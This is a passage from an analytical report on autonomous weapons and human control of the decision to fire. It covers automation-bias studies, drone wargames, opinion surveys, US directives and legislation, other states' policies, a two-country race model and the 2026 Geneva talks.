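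People switched in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. If the advice was wrong half the time, it agreed with the person's first answer in about half of those rounds, leaving little reason to switch. If people switched only when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched in about 46 percent of the disagreements.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to follow its advice. Their predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The pattern is plausible, but few participants were near the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,016 got both questions on AI knowledge completely right.

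Confidence also mattered. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got every one wrong. But on average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the switching was probably sensible.

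Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would identify aircraft in a war. The comparison is doubtful for a trained crew, who should do better than chance. But training doesn't always make people more sceptical, as the Patriot crews' training showed. The participants also had to answer before they saw any advice, while an operator watching an automated weapon usually sees the machine's classification first and may never form an independent opinion. Nobody in the experiment thought that a wrong answer would kill anyone, and in a real war that risk could make people either more careful or more willing to defer.

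The study measures how far people follow advice, which is only part of what an operator with a veto does. Research on this question is also limited outside the military. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review covering fields such as healthcare and law, Romeo and Conti (2025) find that there is still little research on modern AI at work.

### A few seconds to object

The value of a human veto depends on which attacks it stops. In an invented example, software is about to make 100 attacks, 10 of them against wrong targets. A hurried operator who objects to 30 percent of the wrong attacks and 10 percent of the valid ones stops 3 wrong attacks and 9 valid ones. That veto is worth having only if a wrong attack is at least three times as bad as a missed opportunity. An operator with a clearer picture and more time might stop 8 wrong attacks and 4 or 5 valid ones, and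 that veto would be worth having even if a wrong attack were no worse than a missed opportunity.

In most planned strikes, hitting a family's car is far more than three times as bad as letting a truck get away, so even the hurried operator is useful. The balance is different on a ship under missile attack, where an operator who wrongly blocks one interception or hesitates for several seconds could let a missile kill dozens of sailors.

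One option for dealing with an operator's weak veto is to strengthen it. Designers could ask operators for their own judgement before showing them the software's, as Horowitz and Kahn did, and show them the original picture as well as a symbol on a screen. They could also make the weapon hold its fire when the operator doesn't respond. These measures take time and limit how many weapons one person can supervise, so the armed forces would lose some of the benefit they wanted from automation. Strengthening the veto is also impossible when jamming has cut the link.

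The other option is to remove the veto. If an operator approves almost everything, the veto adds delay and may give commanders false confidence that someone is checking. Kendall, now out of office, takes this view, at least for software that has proved itself. *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026) reports that he told a discussion at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let the AI do it".

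Kendall's condition is reasonable but hard to meet. An air force would have to compare the software with people who had enough time and good information, because software can easily beat a tired operator who has only seven seconds. It would also have to run the comparison in conditions like those of the planned war. The DASH trials don't provide that evidence, because their targets were identified in advance.

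If the veto were removed, people would still choose the area, the time and the kinds of target, and decide when to switch the weapon off. When an operator has only two or three seconds to use a veto, these earlier decisions probably do more than the veto to prevent a wrong attack. That is a reason to spend more effort on them, but not to remove the veto from strikes that are not urgent.

### Losing a machine or losing a crew

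In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly respond. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) opens with this contrast and tests whether the absence of a crew could explain it.

He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team played American military planners in a crisis between two invented countries, Katunia and the US ally Dakastan. In the scenario, a Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The teams then had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

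None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. They proposed steps such as diplomatic protests, sanctions and fighter escorts for future flights. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. The mood was lighter among the teams that lost a drone. Their players joked about the loss, and one team agreed that it was "not going to war over a Predator".

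Seven teams is a very small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whichever version they read, the chance of randomly assigning the crewed version to exactly those three is 1 in 35.

Lin-Greenberg supported this with a survey experiment on 158 American military officers, who read a similar story and chose one of five responses, from doing nothing to a limited airstrike. On average, the officers chose a milder response when the aircraft was a drone, even compared with a crewed aircraft whose pilot had been captured or rescued. The deaths in the wargame therefore don't explain the whole difference.

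A real government would not necessarily behave as the players did. The players were Americans with military backgrounds, while elected leaders also have to worry about voters. The drone in the game was an older, unarmed model that some players considered disposable. Three of the four drone teams still worried about looking weak, and one threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to wear off if a country keeps losing drones.

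Some historical cases support this, including Trump's decision to call off a strike on Iran after it shot down an American drone in 2019. But countries don't always retaliate when a crew is killed. After North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States sent a large naval force to the region but didn't attack.

### Does safety make war more likely?

Many scholars worry that leaders will start more fights if they can do so without risking their own people. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) accepts this point, citing studies which found that American presidents, national security officials and the public are all more willing to use drones than crewed aircraft. He argues that drones make conflict more frequent but each conflict less likely to escalate.

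The two effects work in opposite directions, and the number of wars depends on the number of confrontations multiplied by the chance that each becomes a war. If drones doubled the number of confrontations, that chance would have to fall by more than half for the number of wars to fall. No experiment can supply these figures, because wargames start after someone has already sent the aircraft, and surveys measure approval of a hypothetical strike, which is very different from a decision to launch one.

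Support for drone strikes also depends on what people are told. Sarah Kreps (2014) found that the questions in polls showing strong American support had tended to be worded as if strikes were legal and aimed only at militants, as the government claimed but others disputed. Support was lower when the questions raised doubts about those claims. In a later survey experiment, Kreps and Wallace (2016) found that legal criticism lowered support more than doubts about whether the strikes worked. So people still care whom the strikes kill, even though the safety of the crew makes strikes easier to approve.

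Restraint after losing a drone can also invite attacks on drones. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft when nobody was aboard. The MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes his book, where he writes that the uses of drones create "new rungs on the escalation ladder". A country can use drones to escalate without starting a war, but its leader may misjudge how far it can go before one begins.

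All of this evidence concerns the side that loses the aircraft. When a drone kills people, the victims' government must answer for those deaths and has no obvious reason to be lenient just because the aircraft was uncrewed. For strike drones, the deaths probably matter more than the loss of the machine, as at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, where three people died and Russia lost a cheap drone.

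These experiments therefore apply to removing the crew but provide very little evidence about removing the human decision to fire. Both kinds of drone protect the attacker's pilots equally well, so the temptation to start a fight should be similar. An autonomous drone could also attack something its owners never meant to hit, and the victims' government would then have to decide whether to believe the attack was a mistake.

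### What the public accepts

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey on six military uses of AI. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 people each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States to rate how appropriate each use was on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to an AI-controlled system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

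People were fairly tolerant of most of these uses. In every country, they preferred non-lethal uses to lethal ones and rated the system that kills without human intervention lowest. Its average rating still fell below the scale's midpoint only in Britain (3.89). The question described it as a defence system, which may have made it more acceptable. The researchers expect that principled opposition to lethal autonomy would have mattered even more if the question had described an attacking weapon.

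The best predictor of support was how much a person thought AI benefits society. Each extra point on the scale for that belief was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for each extra point on a scale of hawkishness. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to support for the six uses taken together, but it clearly lowered support for the fully autonomous one.

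Jungherr and colleagues expected people who worry about AI's risks to be less supportive, but these people were slightly more supportive. Some respondents may think that if a technology is dangerous, their own country must have it. This would fit the fear of rivals that drives some governments towards autonomous weapons, though a single survey can't establish why people answered as they did.

Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in support. But the survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where many more people have direct experience of drone warfare. It also can't show how people would react to an actual incident, such as an autonomous defence system hitting a school bus, which might change the answer of someone who had rated the system 4 out of 7.

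### What soldiers want

The evidence is mixed on whether soldiers welcome uncrewed and autonomous weapons, even though these weapons could save their lives. Macdonald and Schneider (2019) surveyed American troops who direct air strikes close to friendly forces and found that they tended to prefer crewed aircraft to remotely piloted ones, especially when soldiers on the ground were in danger. A person decides when to fire in either case. But removing the crew protects only the pilot. Soldiers on the ground still bear the risk of a badly aimed bomb, and the troops surveyed apparently trusted a pilot overhead more than a remote one.

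Officers have similar reservations about autonomy. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. He reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023 that these officers didn't automatically trust AI-enhanced weapons, but were more willing to trust them with human oversight. He also found that officers could support adopting such weapons without trusting them. This makes sense if they expect an enemy to have the same weapons, but it means a military's decision to buy them is weak evidence that its officers trust them.

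The clearest recent statement of the case against is *We Shot the Wrong People* by Ray Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost in August 2009, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, and his men shot at the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

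Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but he doesn't conclude that a machine should have made the decision. He argues that AI can't replace human judgement in close combat on the ground. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier uses context and behaviour to tell which. In his view, software only compares patterns of pixels with what it has learned, and more data won't fix this.

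His own story fits that argument poorly because it describes an experienced leader making a mistake even though every source agreed. The claim that machines can't truly judge doesn't settle whether software would have done better, which depends on error rates. A program that doesn't understand what a child is could still shoot fewer children, or many more, than frightened soldiers do.

Ramos is more convincing when he allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in well-organised airspace, where there is less to confuse with a target. This agrees with what armed forces have accepted in the past and with the base-rate arithmetic. But the sky can be more confusing than he suggests, as it was when American missiles hit the Tornado and the two F/A-18s.

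He also raises the issue of accountability, which an error rate doesn't measure. After the shooting, he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. When software chooses the target, the person who switched it on may not know why it fired. Armies depend on officers who can explain their decisions and learn from them, so they have a practical reason to care about this even if the software makes fewer mistakes.

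Experience can raise or lower soldiers' trust in a technology. Nguyen told the Air Force that she had been sceptical of AI before the planning trial and trusted it more afterwards. Ukrainian crews gave up on cheap guidance kits that didn't work and returned to the technology when it improved. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the US Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions to make its leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents.

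The software these soldiers have come to trust mostly drafts plans or steers drones to targets they have chosen. They can see the result and reject it, or at least learn from it. A drone that picks its own target without a link to its operator gives them much less information for judging it. Soldiers therefore seem to want much of what the incentives predict, including safety, speed and protection from jamming, but there is little sign so far that many want to give up the choice of target to get it.

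## What governments order, fund and give as reasons

Few soldiers seem eager to give up the choice of target, so the most visible pressure to automate it comes from governments. Officials' statements about it are weak evidence, because officials can promise speed or human control without having to deliver either. Their orders, deadlines and budgets are better evidence, but many of these cover uncrewed weapons in general and don't specify whether a person or the weapon decides to fire.

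### What the Pentagon's review requires

The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 to reduce the risk that a weapon would fail and attack something its users didn't intend to hit, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The policy chief, the vice chairman and the head of acquisition must then approve it before troops receive it. The weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. It must operate only within a limited area, resist enemy tampering and give its users a way to stop it.

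Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). An officer can propose a drone that hunts for vehicles by itself and get it built if the senior officials agree.

The original 2012 version did address jamming. If an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon lost its link, it could not choose targets that no operator had selected. The rule still allowed autonomous weapons, but a developer who wanted a drone to keep searching for targets after losing its link had to submit it for review as one.

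The 2023 revision is weak evidence of any new pressure. Horowitz said the Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that this deadline determined the timing. The main practical change was to spell out how to start and carry out a review, which people had found unclear, according to a second Breaking Defense article.

It is hard to tell how strict the review is. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has disclosed very little about which weapons have gone through it. Outsiders therefore can't know whether several weapons have failed the review or nobody has had to use it.

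### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several oversight requirements from the Biden administration. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. CSIS describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the Pentagon's ten-year rule already set one. Annual reviews are still a big change because they give the Pentagon a chance to remove safeguards every year.

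The memorandum's stated aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial or open-source AI. "Rapid deployment" here refers to how fast the Pentagon can get software to its troops, not how fast a weapon fires. An army could field new software every month and still have a person approve each attack. The memorandum is therefore good evidence that the White House wants fewer delays in buying AI, but weak evidence that it wants to remove people from the decision to attack.

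The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December it was not publicly clear whether the Pentagon had finished the rewrite, and no revised text had come to light. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may be withholding a new version. A 2023 law requires it to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

A week after Trump signed the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat who fought in Iraq as a Marine, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and whether allies had been told about such weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that works on these weapons, had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. He asked for answers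 by 26 June.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official responded to such worries by saying that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and attributed this principle to Directive 3000.09. The statement may describe current practice accurately, but the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and much of it explains how to get approval for weapons that work without one.

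Horowitz, now out of government, told NOTUS that the rewrite doesn't worry him much because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He would prefer Congress to write the human role into law.

### What Congress might require

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a text that urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons while setting conditions on them. Republicans on the committee accepted language that came largely from a Democratic bill. Under the draft:

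- Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control if it fails.
- The weapon must give them enough data to monitor it, and keep a record of how it selected targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- The existing review would become law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting the directive.
- AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

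If courts and officials read the supervision rule strictly, it would rule out the weapons for which the jamming argument is strongest, because nobody can supervise or stop a drone that has no link. On a looser reading, a drone complies if it has a link but keeps going when jamming cuts it. The rule on records has a similar gap, because a record stored on a one-way drone is usually destroyed with it. The draft leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" almost as vague as the directive does, though its detailed requirements make the phrase somewhat clearer.

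A separate proposal, in bill text collected by ETO AGORA, would require the defence secretary to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Waivers would be unusually good evidence of motive because officials have to argue that a particular weapon is too urgent for the normal review, so they would have to say whether the problem was jamming, speed or a shortage of operators.

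Price (2026) reported in late October, in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, that Congress was still considering safeguards. The committee's draft shows what senators of both parties could accept in June, but it doesn't yet constrain anyone.

### The change in targeting doctrine

The US military's joint targeting doctrine, which its services share as guidance on choosing and striking targets, seems to give the most direct official reason for removing the human decision. Bloomberg reported on a revised version in June 2026, citing an internal Pentagon document. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) relays that report in Chinese. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making American policy look reckless, so its wording needs some caution.

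By this account, people initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine describes a possible future shift to systems in which AI initiates them under human control, a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The document reportedly adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' success with AI may require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs said the revision came from years of study and lessons from various situations.

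The summary gives two reasons, speed and rivals, and does not mention jamming. The passage is a forecast, not an order, since a commander who wanted to use a fully autonomous weapon would still need the approvals under Directive 3000.09. But forecasts in doctrine have practical effects, because officers train with doctrine and planners use it to justify budget requests.

### A new command and its budget

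Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon wants to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and have the command partly operational by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass a law. The Senate committee had recommended a similar command in June.

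Despite its name, the command's approved mission is about "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". This wording covers production, price and adaptation, but not who chooses targets. Hegseth made the same argument when he named the project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle where English archers with cheap longbows defeated expensively armoured French troops. The command is strong evidence of pressure to replace crewed weapons with many cheap uncrewed ones. It is only indirect evidence of pressure to automate the decision to fire, because an army can win a cost exchange with remotely piloted drones. Staffing links the two pressures, since an army with far more drones than pilots will want each drone to need less of a pilot's work.

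According to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), Hegseth had already put offensive and defensive uncrewed systems under a single manager who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. In January he had called for an "AI-first" force.

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 gave autonomous systems their own line for the first time, at $13.4 billion. That included about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft and about $1.2 billion for software to make different systems work together. The aircraft would be much the same whether a person or a program picked the targets, and the software money covers navigation and coordination as well as targeting.

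The Pentagon's request to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds for 2027, reported by the Arms Control Association, may reveal more than these increases do. Hegseth had already cut the office's staff by about half in 2025. Under the Senate draft, the office would have to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". Such testing is expensive because it takes many trial attacks to show that mistakes are rare. Congress may refuse the cut, but an administration that expected to rely on proven target recognition would have a strong reason to pay for more testing.

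### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out partly over fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the company wanted to keep an exception for such weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that current models were not reliable enough for these weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might become important for defence. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement.

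The dispute shows that the Pentagon objects to a supplier limiting how the military fights. It might object even if it had no plans for the weapons in question, so the dispute doesn't establish that it wanted Anthropic's software to choose targets.

### Ukraine, Russia, China, Britain and France

Ukraine's official policy is stricter than the American one because it requires a person to make any decision to strike. The policy is also under much more pressure. Ukraine created a separate military branch for uncrewed systems in 2024, its soldiers are scarce, and its drones face jamming every day. Its former defence minister has acknowledged tests of weapons that choose their own targets in Crimea, and its officials have discussed looser rules with manufacturers. Practice seems to be departing from policy, probably because of jamming, reach and the danger to operators.

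Russia has argued in working papers for the Geneva talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control. That position would allow almost any autonomous weapon, including a drone that flies to a gas station without an operator link and searches there for a target. Russia also set up its own branch for uncrewed systems in 2025. It publishes no account of how its commanders approve autonomous attacks, so researchers have to infer its practice from wreckage.

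In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. It would prohibit only "unacceptable" ones, which China described by five characteristics: they are lethal, act without human control throughout the mission, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, hardly any would qualify. The Harpy, which China bought from Israel, would not, because it attacks only radars. China would give up almost nothing, because an army has little use for a weapon that kills indiscriminately and that nobody can stop. China displayed several large uncrewed jets at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but the display didn't show who would decide when they fire.

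Britain's 2022 policy on military AI rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be live supervision or setting the weapon's limits in advance, so a loitering munition confined to a certain area and class of target might be allowed. In 2025 the government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to link sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, raises concerns about human control in Britain's plans and about the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to show that the human involvement it promises prevents mistakes.

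France has the strictest stated position of the five. It says a human must stay in the decision-making loop, according to Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). But in 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee, while rejecting fully autonomous weapons, accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions under human command. France also planned to spend about €5 billion on drones between 2024 and 2030, though this doesn't require automating any decision to fire.

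| Country | Stated rule on human control | What its government is doing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with senior review | Rewriting the rules and planning a new command |
| Ukraine | A person decides on every strike | Testing weapons that choose their own targets |
| Russia | Each state decides how to exercise control | Flying drones without a link to an operator |
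| China | Opposes a very narrow class of weapons | Building uncrewed jets |
| Britain | Human involvement that suits the context | Linking sensors and weapons in a targeting network |
| France | A human stays in the loop | Buying drones and accepting partial autonomy |

The American, Russian, Chinese and British positions would probably all allow a weapon that hunts for radars in an area chosen by its operator. All four governments can therefore promise human control while meaning very different things by it.

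### The race as a two-player game

Officials who want faster automation often point to rivals. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy has to take account of "what the adversaries are doing". The argument resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

Suppose two evenly matched countries each decide whether to keep human approval for attacks or to automate it. Let s be the benefit to a country that automates alone, and h the harm to the country it leaves behind. Let c be the cost that a country brings on itself by automating, for example through friendly fire. If both automate, neither has an advantage, and each is left with the cost. In each cell, the first result is country A's and the second is country B's:

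| | B keeps approval | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −h, s − c |
| A automates | s − c, −h | −c, −c |

With invented values of 3 for s, 4 for h and 1 for c, country A gets 2 if it automates and B doesn't, compared with 0 if neither does. If B automates, A gets −1 by automating too and −4 by not automating. A therefore does better by automating whether or not B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with −1, although they would have had 0 if neither had automated.

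The result changes if a country loses more by giving up control. If c is 3.5, a country that automates first gets −0.5, so neither has a reason to start. But if one starts, the other still prefers to follow, because −3.5 is slightly better than −4. Holding back is then the better choice as long as each country thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If c is higher than 4, neither country should automate even if its rival does. The competition argument therefore depends on how much automation helps, whether rivals can trust each other to hold back, and how much a country loses by giving up control.

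Automation helps a great deal when seconds decide the fight, as in the defence of ships, which navies have automated for decades. Speed matters much less for most strikes on land, where the target stays put or can be tracked while an operator decides. Software can already speed up planning while people approve the plans, so automating the approval too would save only the time it takes.

The first country to automate its drones could gain more from resistance to jamming than from speed, because its drones would keep attacking while its rival's lost contact with their operators. The advantage is small wherever fibre-optic cables or lock-on software can overcome jamming. But an army that has no other way to reach moving targets far behind the front will be under pressure to automate even if its enemy never does.

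### Why restraint is hard to verify

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they would have more trouble checking whether a drone needs human approval to attack. That may depend on a software setting, which an army could change after the inspectors leave. Even if a rule required every armed drone to carry a radio, finding the radio would prove little, because the owner could let the drone attack without using it.

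When c is 1 in the game, a country that secretly breaks an agreement gains 2. To deter this, the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty has to exceed 2. If the chance is 50 percent, a penalty of just over 4 is enough, which is about as bad as being left behind. If the chance is 5 percent, the penalty has to exceed 40, and governments are unlikely to impose one that severe over a software setting.

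Captured weapons make detection somewhat easier, as the Molniya wrecks in Ukraine did, but only after an army has used the weapons in a war. Records of how a weapon selected its targets, like those in the Senate draft, could help a country check its own forces, but it would be unlikely to share them with a rival.

The game also includes only the two countries, but two governments that trusted each other completely might still automate their weapons because of a third party. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on these weapons, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, are easy to buy or even make, and that criminals and other non-state groups could get them.

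These difficulties make a complete ban hard to enforce, but more limited agreements could still be useful. Governments could agree to keep autonomous weapons out of cities or not to use them against people. Some violations would come to light through victims, journalists and wreckage, as happened in Zaporizhzhia. A country might also keep such an agreement without much checking if it would gain little by breaking it.

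### Military reasons to keep control

In his letter, Gallego mostly argues that c is larger than advocates of speed assume. He warns that a badly tested weapon could kill American troops, allied troops or civilians in a country that hosts American bases. The host government might then withdraw permission to use its bases or airspace. An enemy that understood this would have a reason to cause such an incident by feeding a hastily fielded weapon signals that lead it to attack the wrong thing. The enemy would need to misdirect the weapon only once, in a place where the mistake would do the most political damage.

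He gives no example of an enemy doing this with an autonomous weapon, but the first part of what he describes has already happened with automated air defences. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the US Air Force almost entirely withdrew the batteries from the war, at least for a while. Commanders who automate too early may therefore end up with less automation than if they had waited.

If an autonomous drone attacks by accident, the victims' government may not believe it was an accident, and the conflict could escalate, harming both sides. A government that counts only the risk to itself will therefore underestimate the total risk.

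Commanders also have a legal reason for caution. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that the commander remains responsible for making sure that force is lawful, because nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. An officer who activates a weapon without knowing what it will attack is responsible for the strike but can't judge whether it will be lawful. Hinds also considers it a moral red line for an algorithm to decide who dies, and better technology wouldn't remove that objection.

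Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of the kill chain makes it easier to kill people and therefore easier to go to war. The evidence for this is weaker than for his other points, because the studies he could cite are about weapons that protect their crews and contain little on who decides to fire.

These reasons for restraint also don't protect everyone equally. An army suffers directly when its weapons hit its own troops, and it may lose bases when they hit an ally's civilians, but it suffers much less when they hit civilians on the enemy's side. Horowitz is probably right that armed forces want reliable weapons, but a weapon that reliably spares friendly troops may still endanger other people. If self-interest were the only limit, c would be high near friendly forces and low deep in enemy territory, where jamming and distance also make autonomy most attractive.

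### What happened in Geneva

By September 2026, two months before the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 70 of the convention's 128 parties (about 55 percent) supported negotiations, as did six other states, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Around 100 states wanted binding rules within a short time, according to AFP's report in Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

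The convention makes decisions by consensus, so any one member can block them. In September, the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions to the experts' draft, two diplomatic sources told Olivia Le Poidevin. The experts then adopted a version that still contained a description of autonomous weapons and affirmed the need for human judgment and control, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch considered that this version fell short of the progress made in the talks.

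Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to limit machines that can kill without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

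Early on 21 November, the delegates compromised by agreeing to "elaborate" an international instrument rather than negotiate one. A group of experts will report in 2028, though the ICRC had wanted rules drafted within a year. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said the talks should settle which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can only regulate. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty softened their demands in the last hours because they feared getting nothing.

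| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Proposed negotiations | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama |
| Wanted something in between | France (a document with binding and non-binding parts), Germany (an "international instrument") |
| Resisted binding rules | United States, Russia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey |

States' positions on a treaty fit their incentives fairly well. The United States, Russia and Israel have major arms industries and are involved in wars where they use drones. Israel makes the Harpy and Turkey the Kargu-2, and a treaty could cost both countries sales. Japan and South Korea have dangerous neighbours and shrinking numbers of young people to recruit, so they may want machines to replace soldiers. Most of the seven states that proposed negotiations have less to lose because they build few such weapons and don't expect to fight a major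 power alone.

France is a partial exception because it is a large arms exporter but still wanted some binding rules. But a treaty that required a human in the loop would barely restrict France if it matched French policy, while it would restrict countries that have made no such promise. Governments seem to prefer rules they already follow. The pattern is not enough to tell which incentive matters most to a given country, and some governments may believe that existing law is enough or want to stay close to the United States.

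Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate one outside this convention. Governments that wanted to ban landmines did so after talks under the convention failed to ban them, and signed their own treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could make them harder to sell and more embarrassing to use, but it would not reassure a country whose main rival stayed out. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had given up landmines under the 1997 treaty, but in 2025 all five decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia.
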